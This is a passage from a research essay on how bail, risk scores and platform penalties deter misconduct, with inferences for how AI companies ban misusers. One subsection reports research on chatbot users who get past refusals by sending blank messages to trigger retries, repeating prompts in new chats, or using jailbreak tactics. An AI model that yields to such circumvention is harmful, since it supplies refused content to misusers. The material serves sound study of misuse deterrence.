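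Matching can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. A judge may have noticed that a defendant had a steady job, and a bond company can refuse a client who seems likely to run. Helland and Tabarrok tried to check for such hidden differences by comparing rearrests, assuming that the type of release doesn't affect whether people commit new crimes. Matched bond company clients and people released on their own recognizance were rearrested at almost the same rate. This is reassuring if the assumption holds, but Albright's estimate for money bail gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

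They also looked at people who were arrested again while free on recognizance. Of those released on recognizance again, 8 percent became long-term fugitives from the first case, compared with 1.5 percent of those whom a bond company bailed out after the second arrest. Both groups had the same type of first release, which makes the comparison fairer, but the lower figure represents only two people out of 134.

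Abrams and Rohlfs (2011), in *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom*, used a randomised experiment in Philadelphia. They estimated that a typical defendant would pay about $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, and that the best level of bail was close to what courts charged before reform. They call their estimates of the best level imprecise. The experiment also measured the combined effect of bail on people who paid and people who stayed in jail, so it can't show how much bail deters.

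Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman (2016), in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail*, used the near-random assignment of defendants to lenient and strict magistrates in Philadelphia between 2010 and 2015. They found no evidence that requiring money bail improved attendance. But their records did not reliably show missed dates, so they counted warrants issued at scheduled hearings. By this measure 1 percent of defendants missed court, while Abrams and Rohlfs had reported 10 to 13 percent in the same city. The study could easily have missed an effect on the absences it did not count.

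The study has better evidence on the harms of money bail. Across Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, money bail raised a defendant's yearly chance of a new charge by 0.7 percentage points, or about 9 percent. It also made conviction more likely, probably because people in jail plead guilty to get out. Requiring any bail increased convictions, but larger amounts had no clear additional effect. Gupta and colleagues did not show the same pattern for court attendance, so their finding is weak evidence on whether a heavier penalty deters more than a light one.

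### Reconciling Kentucky with Philadelphia

Missed court dates rose in Kentucky but not detectably in Philadelphia. Much of the difference is because Philadelphia removed little money bail. The share of defendants released on recognizance there rose by 11 percentage points, but only 4.6 of those points came from defendants who would otherwise have had low money bail. Most of the rest would have had supervised release or unsecured bail.

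If removing money bail in Philadelphia had made 12 in every 100 affected people miss court, as in Kentucky, the rate of missed dates among all eligible defendants would have risen by only about 0.6 percentage points, because 4.6 percent of them were affected. Ouss and Stevenson could rule out only a rise of more than about 0.9 points, so their main result is compatible with Kentucky's.

Philadelphia's reform also left detention unchanged, so it tested only deterrence. Kentucky's freed some people who would otherwise have been jailed, and the 12-point rise there includes their missed court dates. Based on the table's adjusted figures, the rise among people who would have paid their bail was about 9 points if the newly freed missed court 20 percent of the time, and about 3 points if they missed it 35 percent of the time.

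Part of Philadelphia's money bail also resembled unsecured bail, because defendants paid only a deposit up front. On bail of $3,750, the average for amounts below $5,000, the court held $375 and would return $262 if the defendant complied. The remaining $3,375 was a debt, and in 2015 the city had forgiven debts from missed court dates. Kentucky required the full amount up front, most often $500. If defendants ignored the debt, they had roughly half as much to lose in Philadelphia as in Kentucky, despite the much larger bail.

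The results also depend on who was released. Philadelphia's magistrates could choose the people they trusted most, while Kentucky's rules released everyone who qualified. In Kentucky, people whom judges chose to release on recognizance before the programme missed court 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 19.7 percent for people released on recognizance because of the programme. Judges seem able to tell, to some extent, who will come back, so a reform that lets them choose should do less harm per person released.

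The Philadelphia estimates still conflict with Kentucky's result. For the charges where the reform mainly reduced cash bail, they point to fewer missed court dates and seem to rule out an increase close to 12 points. But as explained earlier, the estimate for those charges was implausibly favourable to the reform, so it is a poor reason to dismiss Kentucky's result. The remaining penalties may also have differed, since Philadelphia issues a warrant when someone misses court, while a Kentucky court may send only a notice. If Kentucky defendants had less to fear apart from losing their bail, removing bail would matter more there.

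### Bans that stick and bans that don't

Applying these results to AI accounts is again an inference. A ban that a user can easily undo resembles unsecured bail, in that the company announces a severe penalty that may barely affect the user.

Suppose a scammer makes $200 a month using a chatbot, and replacing a banned account costs $5. A permanent ban costs him about $5 each time he is caught, while a one-week suspension that he couldn't evade would cost him about $50. Because the ban is already permanent, it can be strengthened by making it harder to evade but not by making it longer.

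A deposit would be the closest equivalent to money bail. If the scammer had to leave $100 with the company and lost it when he was banned, the company would not need to find him or stop him from returning. Each new account would cost him another $100. This assumes the company can tell misuse from honest use about as well as before.

Verified identity resembles money bail in that it makes a loss hard to avoid. The company holds no money, but it can refuse to open another account for the same person. The comparison fails if that person can borrow or buy someone else's identity, because the ban is then as easy to get around as it would be without verification. Even a perfectly enforced ban would be a small penalty for someone who never valued the account much.

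Both measures would also burden people who follow the rules. Albright estimates that money bail kept about three people in jail longer for every person whose conduct it improved. An AI deposit wouldn't put anyone in jail, but it would shut out honest users who can't spare the money, and an identity check would shut out those without the right documents. Courts rarely keep bail by mistake, but an AI company that relied on a misuse classifier would sometimes keep an innocent user's deposit.

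## Who adapts to a risk score

A penalty is meant to influence the person who faces it, but a risk score can also change how officials behave. A defendant can do very little about a pretrial score on the night of an arrest. Researchers have found that some judges follow the score, some ignore it, and some follow it for a while and then return to old habits.

### Why defendants can hardly game the score

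Institutions often say they must keep their algorithms secret because people would game any rule they knew. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosing a rule leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The rule relies on facts that are only loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about.
2. People can change those facts.
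3. Changing them is worth the cost, even if several have to change together.
4. The change improves the score without making the person more deserving of a good outcome.

Pretrial tools mostly fail the second condition. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the twelve questions, with their points, from the tool Kentucky used before it adopted the PSA in 2013. A pending case added 7 points, a conviction for felony escape added 3, and earlier misdemeanour convictions added 2. Of the 24 possible points, 19 came from the current charge and the person's record. The other 5 depended on having a settled local address, a means of support, and no history of drug or alcohol abuse. An address or income lowered the score only if it was verified, so the 2 points for drugs or alcohol were probably the easiest to avoid by lying.

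Those 2 points could change a defendant's risk category. Suppose a man has a pending case, a misdemeanour conviction, an earlier missed court date and no settled address, which add up to 13 points. The tool rated 6 to 13 points as moderate risk and anything higher as high risk. If he admits to a drinking problem, he has 15 points and is rated high risk, but if he successfully hides it, he stays at moderate. The PSA doesn't take housing or drinking into account.

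In theory, people could keep their scores low by avoiding arrests and convictions for years. Cofone and Strandburg think it unlikely that anyone would do this to get a better score after a future arrest. Anyone who did would really be a lower risk, so the fourth condition would not be met.

They add that a lie can sometimes correct a mistake. In their example, a tool predicts any rearrest, although the policy is to detain only people likely to be violent. A woman who hides her addiction fools the tool but gets the decision the policy intended. A court couldn't rely on this, because violent people can hide an addiction too.

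Cofone and Strandburg reason from how such tools work and do not count how often defendants try to cheat them. Randomised trials of the PSA can't measure this either, because they compare cases in which the judge saw the score with cases in which the judge didn't, and defendants in both groups had the same reasons to alter the inputs. In the closest check, Albright looked for pretrial officers altering scores in Kentucky's automatic release programme and found no sign of it. None of these studies reports defendants changing their inputs, but they were not designed to catch it.

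### How a recommendation changed Kentucky's judges

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could already ask for the scores, and the law did not change how officers calculated them. Its effect therefore shows how a recommendation influences judges beyond the score itself.

The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90 percent of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been forgoing money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

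In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She used high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as the unaffected group in a difference-in-differences comparison. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent.

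Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between scores of 13 and 14, who had almost the same predicted risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. The recommendation therefore accounts for the remaining 6.2 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 16 percent for people just above the line.

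These estimates are slightly too high because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright concludes that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for people near the line. It also affected people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 points for this group, even though judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk.

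Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect if a release went wrong. In the model, the judge chooses the decision with the lower expected loss. In an invented example, money bail has a 40 percent chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and the judge counts jailing someone as a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 4. If released, the defendant has a 20 percent chance of misbehaving, and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 30, so the expected loss is 6. The judge therefore sets money bail. If the recommendation halves the blame, the expected loss from release falls to 3, and the judge releases the same defendant on the same evidence.

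The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation so they wouldn't have to give a reason, and others may have deferred to the legislature.

The effect also faded. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law found that release without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Albright's data end in mid-2013, too early to show most of the decline. Kentucky switched to the PSA around then, so the new tool may explain part of the later decline.

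Kentucky's automatic release programme, which bypassed judges, raised release on recognizance by about 50 percentage points. It covered only minor charges, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 13 or 15 points from the recommendation. But judges can't drift back to their old habits in cases they don't decide.

### Showing judges the score at random

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for two and a half years. Half of eligible defendants received a PSA at their first court appearance, according to the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

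*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim trial data on 1,891 cases. Defendants didn't know whether the judge had a score, so the score could affect their conduct only through the judge's decision. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from written files without a hearing. The percentages in the table are calculated from the two studies' published figures.

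| | Dane County, without score | Dane County, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends against release on recognizance | 37% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge decides against release on recognizance | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Judge's decision matches the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The tool was stricter than the judges in Dane County and much more lenient than those in Utah. In both places, showing judges the score made them agree with the tool about 6 percentage points more often. This led to more releases in Utah, while in Dane County the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. Most decisions stayed the same. Utah judges who saw the score still refused release on recognizance to 72 percent of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

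Agreeing with a tool is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if the judge demands cash from someone who would have behaved without it, or releases someone who then misbehaves. The first kind of mistake can't be observed directly, but the random assignment provides a way around this problem.

Suppose defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 100, and the judge sees a risk score for only one group. In each group, B defendants would behave if released without bail. Nobody knows B, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the score, the judge releases 75 people without bail, of whom 60 behave and 15 don't. The mistakes are the B − 60 people who needlessly faced bail plus the 15 who misbehaved, or B − 45. With the score, the judge also releases 75, but 62 behave and 13 don't, so there are B −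 49 mistakes. The score therefore prevents 4 mistakes per 100 defendants, whatever B is.

In the real data, the score did not significantly reduce mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that always following the tool would have produced more mistakes than letting the judge decide, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

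*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of judges in its bail data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. This is less favorable to judges than the Dane County result, perhaps because the studies used different tools and courts. Dane County's result also depends on a local table that turned scores into recommendations. With a more lenient table, the same scores would have led to fewer needless demands for cash but also more releases that went wrong.

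Results were better in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more people after it adopted the PSA and related policies, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The county had previously used another risk tool and changed several policies when it adopted the PSA, so the study can't isolate the PSA's effect.

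Virginia used a risk tool for sentencing, which happens after conviction, whereas bail is decided before trial. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined it alongside Kentucky's reform and found little or no effect on incarceration, with wide variation among judges. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the tool, and judges surveyed were divided over whether such tools belong in sentencing. We can infer little about bail from the Virginia evidence, but it also suggests that a tool's effect depends heavily on who uses it.

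### Which mistakes people notice

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. McKay reports that the judge set bail at $7,500 and that White, who could not pay it, spent the next 83 days in jail. Nobody can know whether White would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if he had been released.

A needless detention produces no visible mistake to report, whereas a release that ends in violence can lead the local news. McKay notes that banks have the same problem, since they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

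This gives officials a reason to be too strict. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that elected judges may worry too much about how a bad release would damage their reputation and too little about the harm of unnecessary detention. There is some evidence that judges react to visible crimes. Albright cites a 2023 finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

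A recommendation can shift blame away from an official or onto one. Some New York City judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After the man on $1,000 bail killed six people at the Wisconsin parade, the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. An official who is more lenient than the tool recommends may therefore be blamed more than one who never had a tool.

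AI companies probably face some of the same pressure when they set thresholds, though this is an inference. A chatbot user who carries out an attack would attract far more attention than a student who loses an account by mistake. Companies revise their rules about dangerous users, as OpenAI did in 2026 with its criteria for referring people to the police, but those criteria are separate from any threshold for bans.

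Companies also have reasons to avoid wrongful bans that don't apply to judges' decisions. Reviewers can check a ban against the conversation, and a company loses revenue when it bans a paying customer, whether or not the customer misused the service. Companies may therefore set strict thresholds for violence and weapons, where one missed case could cause a scandal, and looser ones for spam, which rarely makes the news. Outsiders can't check whether they do while the thresholds are secret.

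The staff who review flags may resemble judges more than the company as a whole does. If a reviewer dismisses a flag and the user later hurts someone, the company can trace the decision to that reviewer. If the reviewer bans an innocent person, the user may never appeal. If Albright's explanation is right, changing the recommended action from a ban to a warning could make reviewers more lenient even if the classifier stayed the same. The effect might fade, as it did in Kentucky, unless the company automated the decision.

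### When people can change the inputs

Colombia used a poverty score, based on a household survey, to decide which households could get benefits such as subsidised health insurance. Survey answers are much easier to change than a criminal record. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that scores suddenly began to bunch just on the eligible side of the cutoff. The change coincided with the release of the scoring formula to local officials.

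The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive. This suggests that local politicians helped alter the scores to win votes, so households may have been responsible for only part of the manipulation. Even when a score's inputs are easy to change, the people who administer it may do most of the gaming.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya on the people being scored. Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that score applicants on how they use their phones, and an estimated 27 percent of adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. The researchers built a similar app, gave it to 1,557 people, and used data on their phone use to decide who received cash.

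Participants earned a reward if the app guessed that they had a high income, so they had a reason to use their phones as a richer person would. Some could see how much weight the app gave to each kind of phone use. According to the summary in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), these people tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts. People who couldn't see the weights responded even more erratically and often failed to change their behaviour in the right direction.

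The Kenyan result shows that people will change their behaviour to get a better score when they control the inputs. It also suggests that secrecy can make gaming the score harder, at least for ordinary people. But the experiment paid participants to influence the app's guess, so it can't show how many people would try without such an offer. The reward was also cash rather than continued access to a service, and people with more at stake might try harder.

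### From forecasting conduct to judging it

A misuse classifier reads words the user chooses, so in this respect it is closer to the Kenyan app than to a pretrial score. The table applies Cofone and Strandburg's conditions to both kinds of system. The entries for misuse classifiers are inferences.

| Condition for harmful gaming | Pretrial risk score | Misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs are loosely tied to what matters | Partly, because a past record predicts future conduct imperfectly | Partly, because a novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question |
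| People can change the inputs | Hardly, because age and past record are fixed | Yes, by rewording a prompt |
| The change is worth the cost | Rarely | Often, if rewording is quick and the answer stays useful |
| The change leaves the person no more deserving | Yes for a lie, no for a genuinely cleaner record | Yes, if the request has the same harmful purpose |

AI companies therefore have a better argument for secrecy than courts do. But Cofone and Strandburg warn that institutions can exaggerate the threat of gaming to avoid scrutiny. They add that institutions can often disclose which facts they use without revealing how they combine them. For example, a company could say whether repeated refusals count towards a ban without saying how many it takes.

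Secrecy may also protect an AI service less than the Kenyan experiment suggests. A misuser can try one wording after another and see which get an answer. Every failed attempt risks another flag, but this matters little if the account is easy to replace. But the Kenyan participants only had to change the app's guess, while a misuser also has to get a useful answer.

Some misuse detection systems rely partly on past conduct. If a company bans accounts after several violations, earlier flags work like a criminal record, and the user can't remove them by rewording the next prompt. Unlike a criminal record, the flags may not follow the user to a new account.

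Heavier penalties work differently in the two systems because a risk score forecasts future conduct, while a misuse flag judges present conduct. An arrested defendant can no longer change his score, so the detection gap for the score is zero. A harsher response to high scores therefore gives him no immediate reason to behave better, although the threat of forfeiting bail can give him one.

A ban can deter in a way that a high risk score cannot, because a misuser can avoid the next flag by stopping the misuse. He may also be able to avoid it by hiding the misuse, and in the theory of cheating, the option to hide makes heavier penalties less effective.

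Neither a score nor a flag shows whether the penalty will help. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what someone will do without an intervention, not how the intervention would change it. They therefore divide defendants into four groups: those who would behave with or without cash bail, those whom bail would keep out of trouble, those who would offend either way, and those whom bail would make worse.

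The same distinctions apply to bans, though this is again an inference. Some flagged users would stop after a warning, some would stop only if banned, and some would carry on from another account. A few might respond to a ban by hiding their misuse, which would make them harder to catch. A company can read the flagged conversation to see what someone asked for, but it can't reliably tell from that which group the person belongs to.

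## What warnings and suspensions do on social platforms

Social platforms have warned and suspended people for years, so their records give some idea of how many stop breaking the rules after a warning. The penalty, losing an account, is also closer to an AI company's than anything a court imposes.

### Warnings from strangers on Twitter

A threat of suspension works only if people believe it. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, therefore looked for Twitter users who posted hateful language and followed someone whom Twitter had just suspended. They found them in four steps:

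1. In July 2020 they downloaded 600,000 recent tweets that contained at least one word from a dictionary of hateful terms. These came from 38,444 users.
2. They kept the 5,754 users who had joined that year, because they expected Twitter to suspend new accounts more often, and began saving lists of their followers.
3. Over the next two weeks Twitter suspended 59 of these users.
4. The researchers kept 27 of the suspended users, who had enough suitable followers. Together they had 4,327 followers who used a hateful term in at least 3 percent of their own tweets.

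The researchers randomly divided these followers into a control group, which received no tweet, and six groups that each received a different public tweet. Every tweet named the suspended account and said the sender suspected it was suspended for hateful language. *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021) quotes some of the wording that followed. One version read "If you continue to use hate speech, you might get suspended temporarily." A harsher one said "you might lose your posts, friends and followers, and not get your account back." A polite one told people they had "every right to express" themselves before it mentioned suspension.

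Before the experiment, about 7 percent of the average participant's tweets contained a hateful term. This share fell by 0.7 percentage points, or a tenth, in the week after the warning, but the effect was gone a month later. The average participant posted about eight tweets a day, so the warning prevented roughly one hateful tweet that week for every two or three people who received it.

The polite version did best, with a fall of 15 to 20 percent. The two versions that stressed what people would lose if suspended did worst, and neither had a statistically significant effect by itself. People with more followers or busier accounts had more to lose, but they did not respond detectably more. These results give little support to the view that people respond more to warnings when more is at risk, but they don't refute it, because each version went to only about 600 people and the differences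 between versions could be due to chance.

The warning may have changed what people believed about the stakes and the detection gap in the compliance formula, though it changed neither. Someone who learns that Twitter has suspended a similar user may expect to be caught too. The warning may also have made people think about their language without scaring them, much as court reminders help people who have forgotten a date. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that all that matters may be "people realizing that somebody's watching them" (*Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*).

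The experiment has two other weaknesses as a guide to official warnings. The researchers counted words on a list, so a user who switched to coded spellings would seem to have improved. The warnings also came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers. A warning from Twitter itself would be more credible, but it might also cause more resentment. More than 200 people replied to the researchers' tweets, some angrily and others to ask which of their own tweets had prompted the warning.

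### Facebook comments on either side of a threshold

Warnings from the platform itself seem to have had a larger effect. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied a Facebook classifier that scores each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. If the author has another recent violation, Facebook also blocks them from posting for 24 hours.

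Suppose the threshold for deletion is 0.90. A comment that scores 0.901 is almost the same as one that scores 0.899, and the people who wrote them are probably similar too. If people whose comments scored just above the threshold behave better afterwards than those whose comments scored just below it, the deletion is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Facebook may delete a comment that scores below the real threshold after a user reports it, or leave up one that scores above it. The researchers adjust for this by dividing the change in behaviour by the change in the chance of deletion. In an invented example, crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20 to 70 percent and reduces later violations by 0.06 per person. The threshold causes a deletion for only half of these people, so each deletion prevents an average of 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12,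 violations.

The study covers 412 million comments by 1.3 million adult American users in the summer of 2022. The table shows how a deletion changed the average person's later behaviour. "Violations caught" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Days after the deletion | Violations caught, first offenders | Comments and posts, first offenders | Violations caught, repeat offenders |
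|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12* | −4.6* | −0.11* |
| 14 | −0.14* | −5.7* | −0.16* |
| 21 | −0.20* | −4.0 | −0.17 |
| 28 | −0.19* | −2.0 | −0.28* |

First offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the following week. A deletion therefore cut violations by about half, partly because users commented about a third less. The share of their comments that broke the rules fell by less, from roughly 1.8 to 1.3 percent.

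The effect on violations outlasted the fall in commenting, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call it long-lasting, but it probably weakened after the first week. The table gives running totals, which work out to 0.12 fewer violations by first offenders in the first week and only about 0.07 fewer in the next three weeks combined. This comparison is rough because fewer than half as many users had 28 days of data.

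Facebook suspended repeat offenders for a day and only warned first offenders, yet the effects after a week were almost equal. This doesn't prove that the suspension added nothing, because repeat offenders had already broken the rules after an earlier deletion and may have been harder to deter. The randomised Roblox experiment, in which longer suspensions worked better, is stronger evidence on severity. The Facebook counts exclude the day of suspension, so incapacitation can't explain the result.

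Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on the person who wrote it. A hidden comment loses much of its audience, but Facebook sends a warning only when it deletes a comment, so many people whose comments were hidden may never have noticed. Facebook also hides milder comments than it deletes, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion also prevented about 0.9 later violations by other people. Facebook gave these people no sign that it had deleted anything, so fear of a penalty can't be the cause. More likely, they no longer had an angry comment to answer. A private conversation with a chatbot has no other participants who could be affected in this way.

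All these figures leave out violations that Facebook missed. If some users learned to phrase their threats more carefully, like the cheaters in Penn and Patty's model, the study would count them as reformed.

### Meta gives more warnings before restrictions

In February 2023, Meta made Facebook's penalties lighter for most people who break its rules. Facebook had been quick to impose long penalties, such as a 30-day block on posting. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, announced that restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations. Terrorism, child exploitation and other serious violations would still bring immediate penalties.

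Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, wrote that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes do not break the rules again within 60 days. She concluded that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. But Meta gave no figure for similar people who received no warning, and many of them might have stopped anyway. In the threshold study, first offenders just below the line mostly had nothing deleted, yet they averaged 0.23 violations in the next week, so at least 77 percent of them had none. A week is much shorter than 60 days, but this result suggests that warnings alone can't be credited for the 80 percent figure. Meta also published that figure when it announced the new system, so it doesn't measure how well the system worked.

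A study of AI misuse found almost the same proportion. Users of the social network X can ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter a photograph in a public reply. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) counted 1,526 confirmed cases in which Grok produced a sexualised image of someone without their consent. Of the 839 people who made the requests, 80 percent had only one confirmed case. The remaining 170 people accounted for 56 percent of the images, and the nine most active for 20 percent.

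Even if X had permanently banned every requester after a first confirmed case, and nobody had returned, it would have prevented only 687 of the 1,526 cases (45 percent). The other 839 were first cases, which X could have prevented only by refusing the request or deterring people who had never been penalised.

Meta had another reason for using fewer long blocks. Bickert wrote that they made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. A user blocked for 30 days commits no violations during that time that could justify a permanent ban. An AI company that suspends accounts would have the same problem.

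Some users seem to need only an explanation. Since 2025 Meta has let more people remove a first strike for a less serious violation by completing a short course on the rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that nearly half of respondents said they hadn't known the rule. People with a strike have a reason to say they didn't know, so the true share may be much lower, but a harsher penalty would not have deterred those who really didn't. Meta reported that 80 percent of Facebook users who started the course finished it, but did not report how many broke the rules again.

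Warnings can also let people correct a violation themselves. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says in its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) that Meta sent warnings about more than 100 million probable violations in 12 weeks, and that users deleted the post more than 20 percent of the time. This shows that many people will remove a post when asked, though some might have deleted theirs anyway.

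### Meta requires more confidence before it removes posts

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would stop using its filters to look for every kind of violation and would focus them on illegal and severe ones. For milder violations, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg said the changes meant Meta was "going to catch less bad stuff."

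Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March, and by August the company put the reduction at more than 75 percent. Part of the reason is that Meta removed less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. Removing half as many posts would halve the number of mistakes even if Meta's judgement had not improved.

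Precision probably improved as well. The estimate for December 2024 implies that 80 to 90 percent of removals were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share at more than 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

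Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. It stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Violent and graphic content rose much more:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
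| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence of this content roughly tripled in 18 months, but the new thresholds may have caused only part of the rise. Meta attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, but it then changed how reviewers label the samples. Meta also said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next figures would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so the last row may not be comparable with the others.

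Even a perfect measure of prevalence would not show whether users changed their behaviour. When Meta raises its threshold for removing posts, it leaves up some that it would once have removed, so prevalence rises even if users post the same things as before. To find out whether users became bolder, Meta would have to count violations among everything they tried to post, using the same test before and after the change.

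### What chatbot users do after a refusal

No published study appears to follow chatbot users after a warning or a suspension, but researchers have begun to study what users do after a refusal. Because chatbots' answers vary randomly, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 models to compare what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer.

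The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in the same conversation. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was among users of the original GPT-4. A simple comparison would often have exaggerated the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. For the model Koala-13b, adjusting for the prompt reduced the estimated drop from 21 points to 3.

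Some users become more persistent after a refusal. In a sample of risky conversations with GPT-3.5, 41 percent of the messages that followed a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused. Of the other messages, 78 percent repeated or escalated the request. About 17 percent used jailbreaking tactics (tricks to get around a model's safety training), compared with 5 percent after the model had answered.

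A user who leaves the conversation may not have given up either. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examines 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat, one of the collections of logs that Kireyev used. When users revised an earlier prompt, they did so in a different conversation 94 percent of the time. Kireyev's method would count a user who tried again in a new chat as having left.

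Among sensitive story requests, 17 percent of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the previous text within two hours, compared with 8 percent after other replies. For the average user, repeating the refused text got past the refusal about 36 percent of the time. Users who tried this both in the same conversation and in a new one succeeded 7 percent of the time in the same conversation and 28 percent in a new one. When a series of related prompts included a jailbreak attempt, the first attempt was in the opening prompt 83 percent of the time. Most jailbreaking was therefore not a reaction to a refusal, and these users seem to have expected one and prepared for it.

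These results show how people behave when they risk almost nothing by trying again. If each attempt brought them closer to a ban, they might retry less, or they might disguise their first attempt more carefully.

### Private requests and users who leave

Someone who posts abuse usually wants other people to read it. A suspension takes away that audience, along with friends and followers who may be hard to win back. A chatbot user wants an answer, and a new account, if they can open one, gives equally good answers from the first day. Bans may therefore deter AI misuse less than evidence from social platforms suggests, except among users whose accounts hold work they can't replace.

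*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) studied searches for child sexual abuse material on the dark web, which are closer to private requests. It tested different warnings on people whose searches triggered one, and in one experiment the message was chosen at random each day. Every alternative led more people to click through to sources of help than a neutral message did. But the study detected no change in how often people made such searches after the new warnings were introduced. This shows that people can respond to a message without changing the behaviour that prompted it, but not that warnings in general fail, because the study compared warnings with each other.

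People who leave a platform can also make a penalty look more effective than it is. Suppose a company warns 1,000 users who each break a rule once a month. If 200 of them move to a rival service and keep breaking the rules there, while the other 800 change nothing, violations on the first service fall by 20 percent although nobody behaves better. The Facebook study would count a user who left as having no further violations.

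### What a randomised test of AI warnings would measure

An AI company could avoid several of these problems with a randomised trial. It could assign each account with a first, less serious violation to one of three groups. The model would refuse prohibited requests in every group, so the company would not have to help anyone cause harm.

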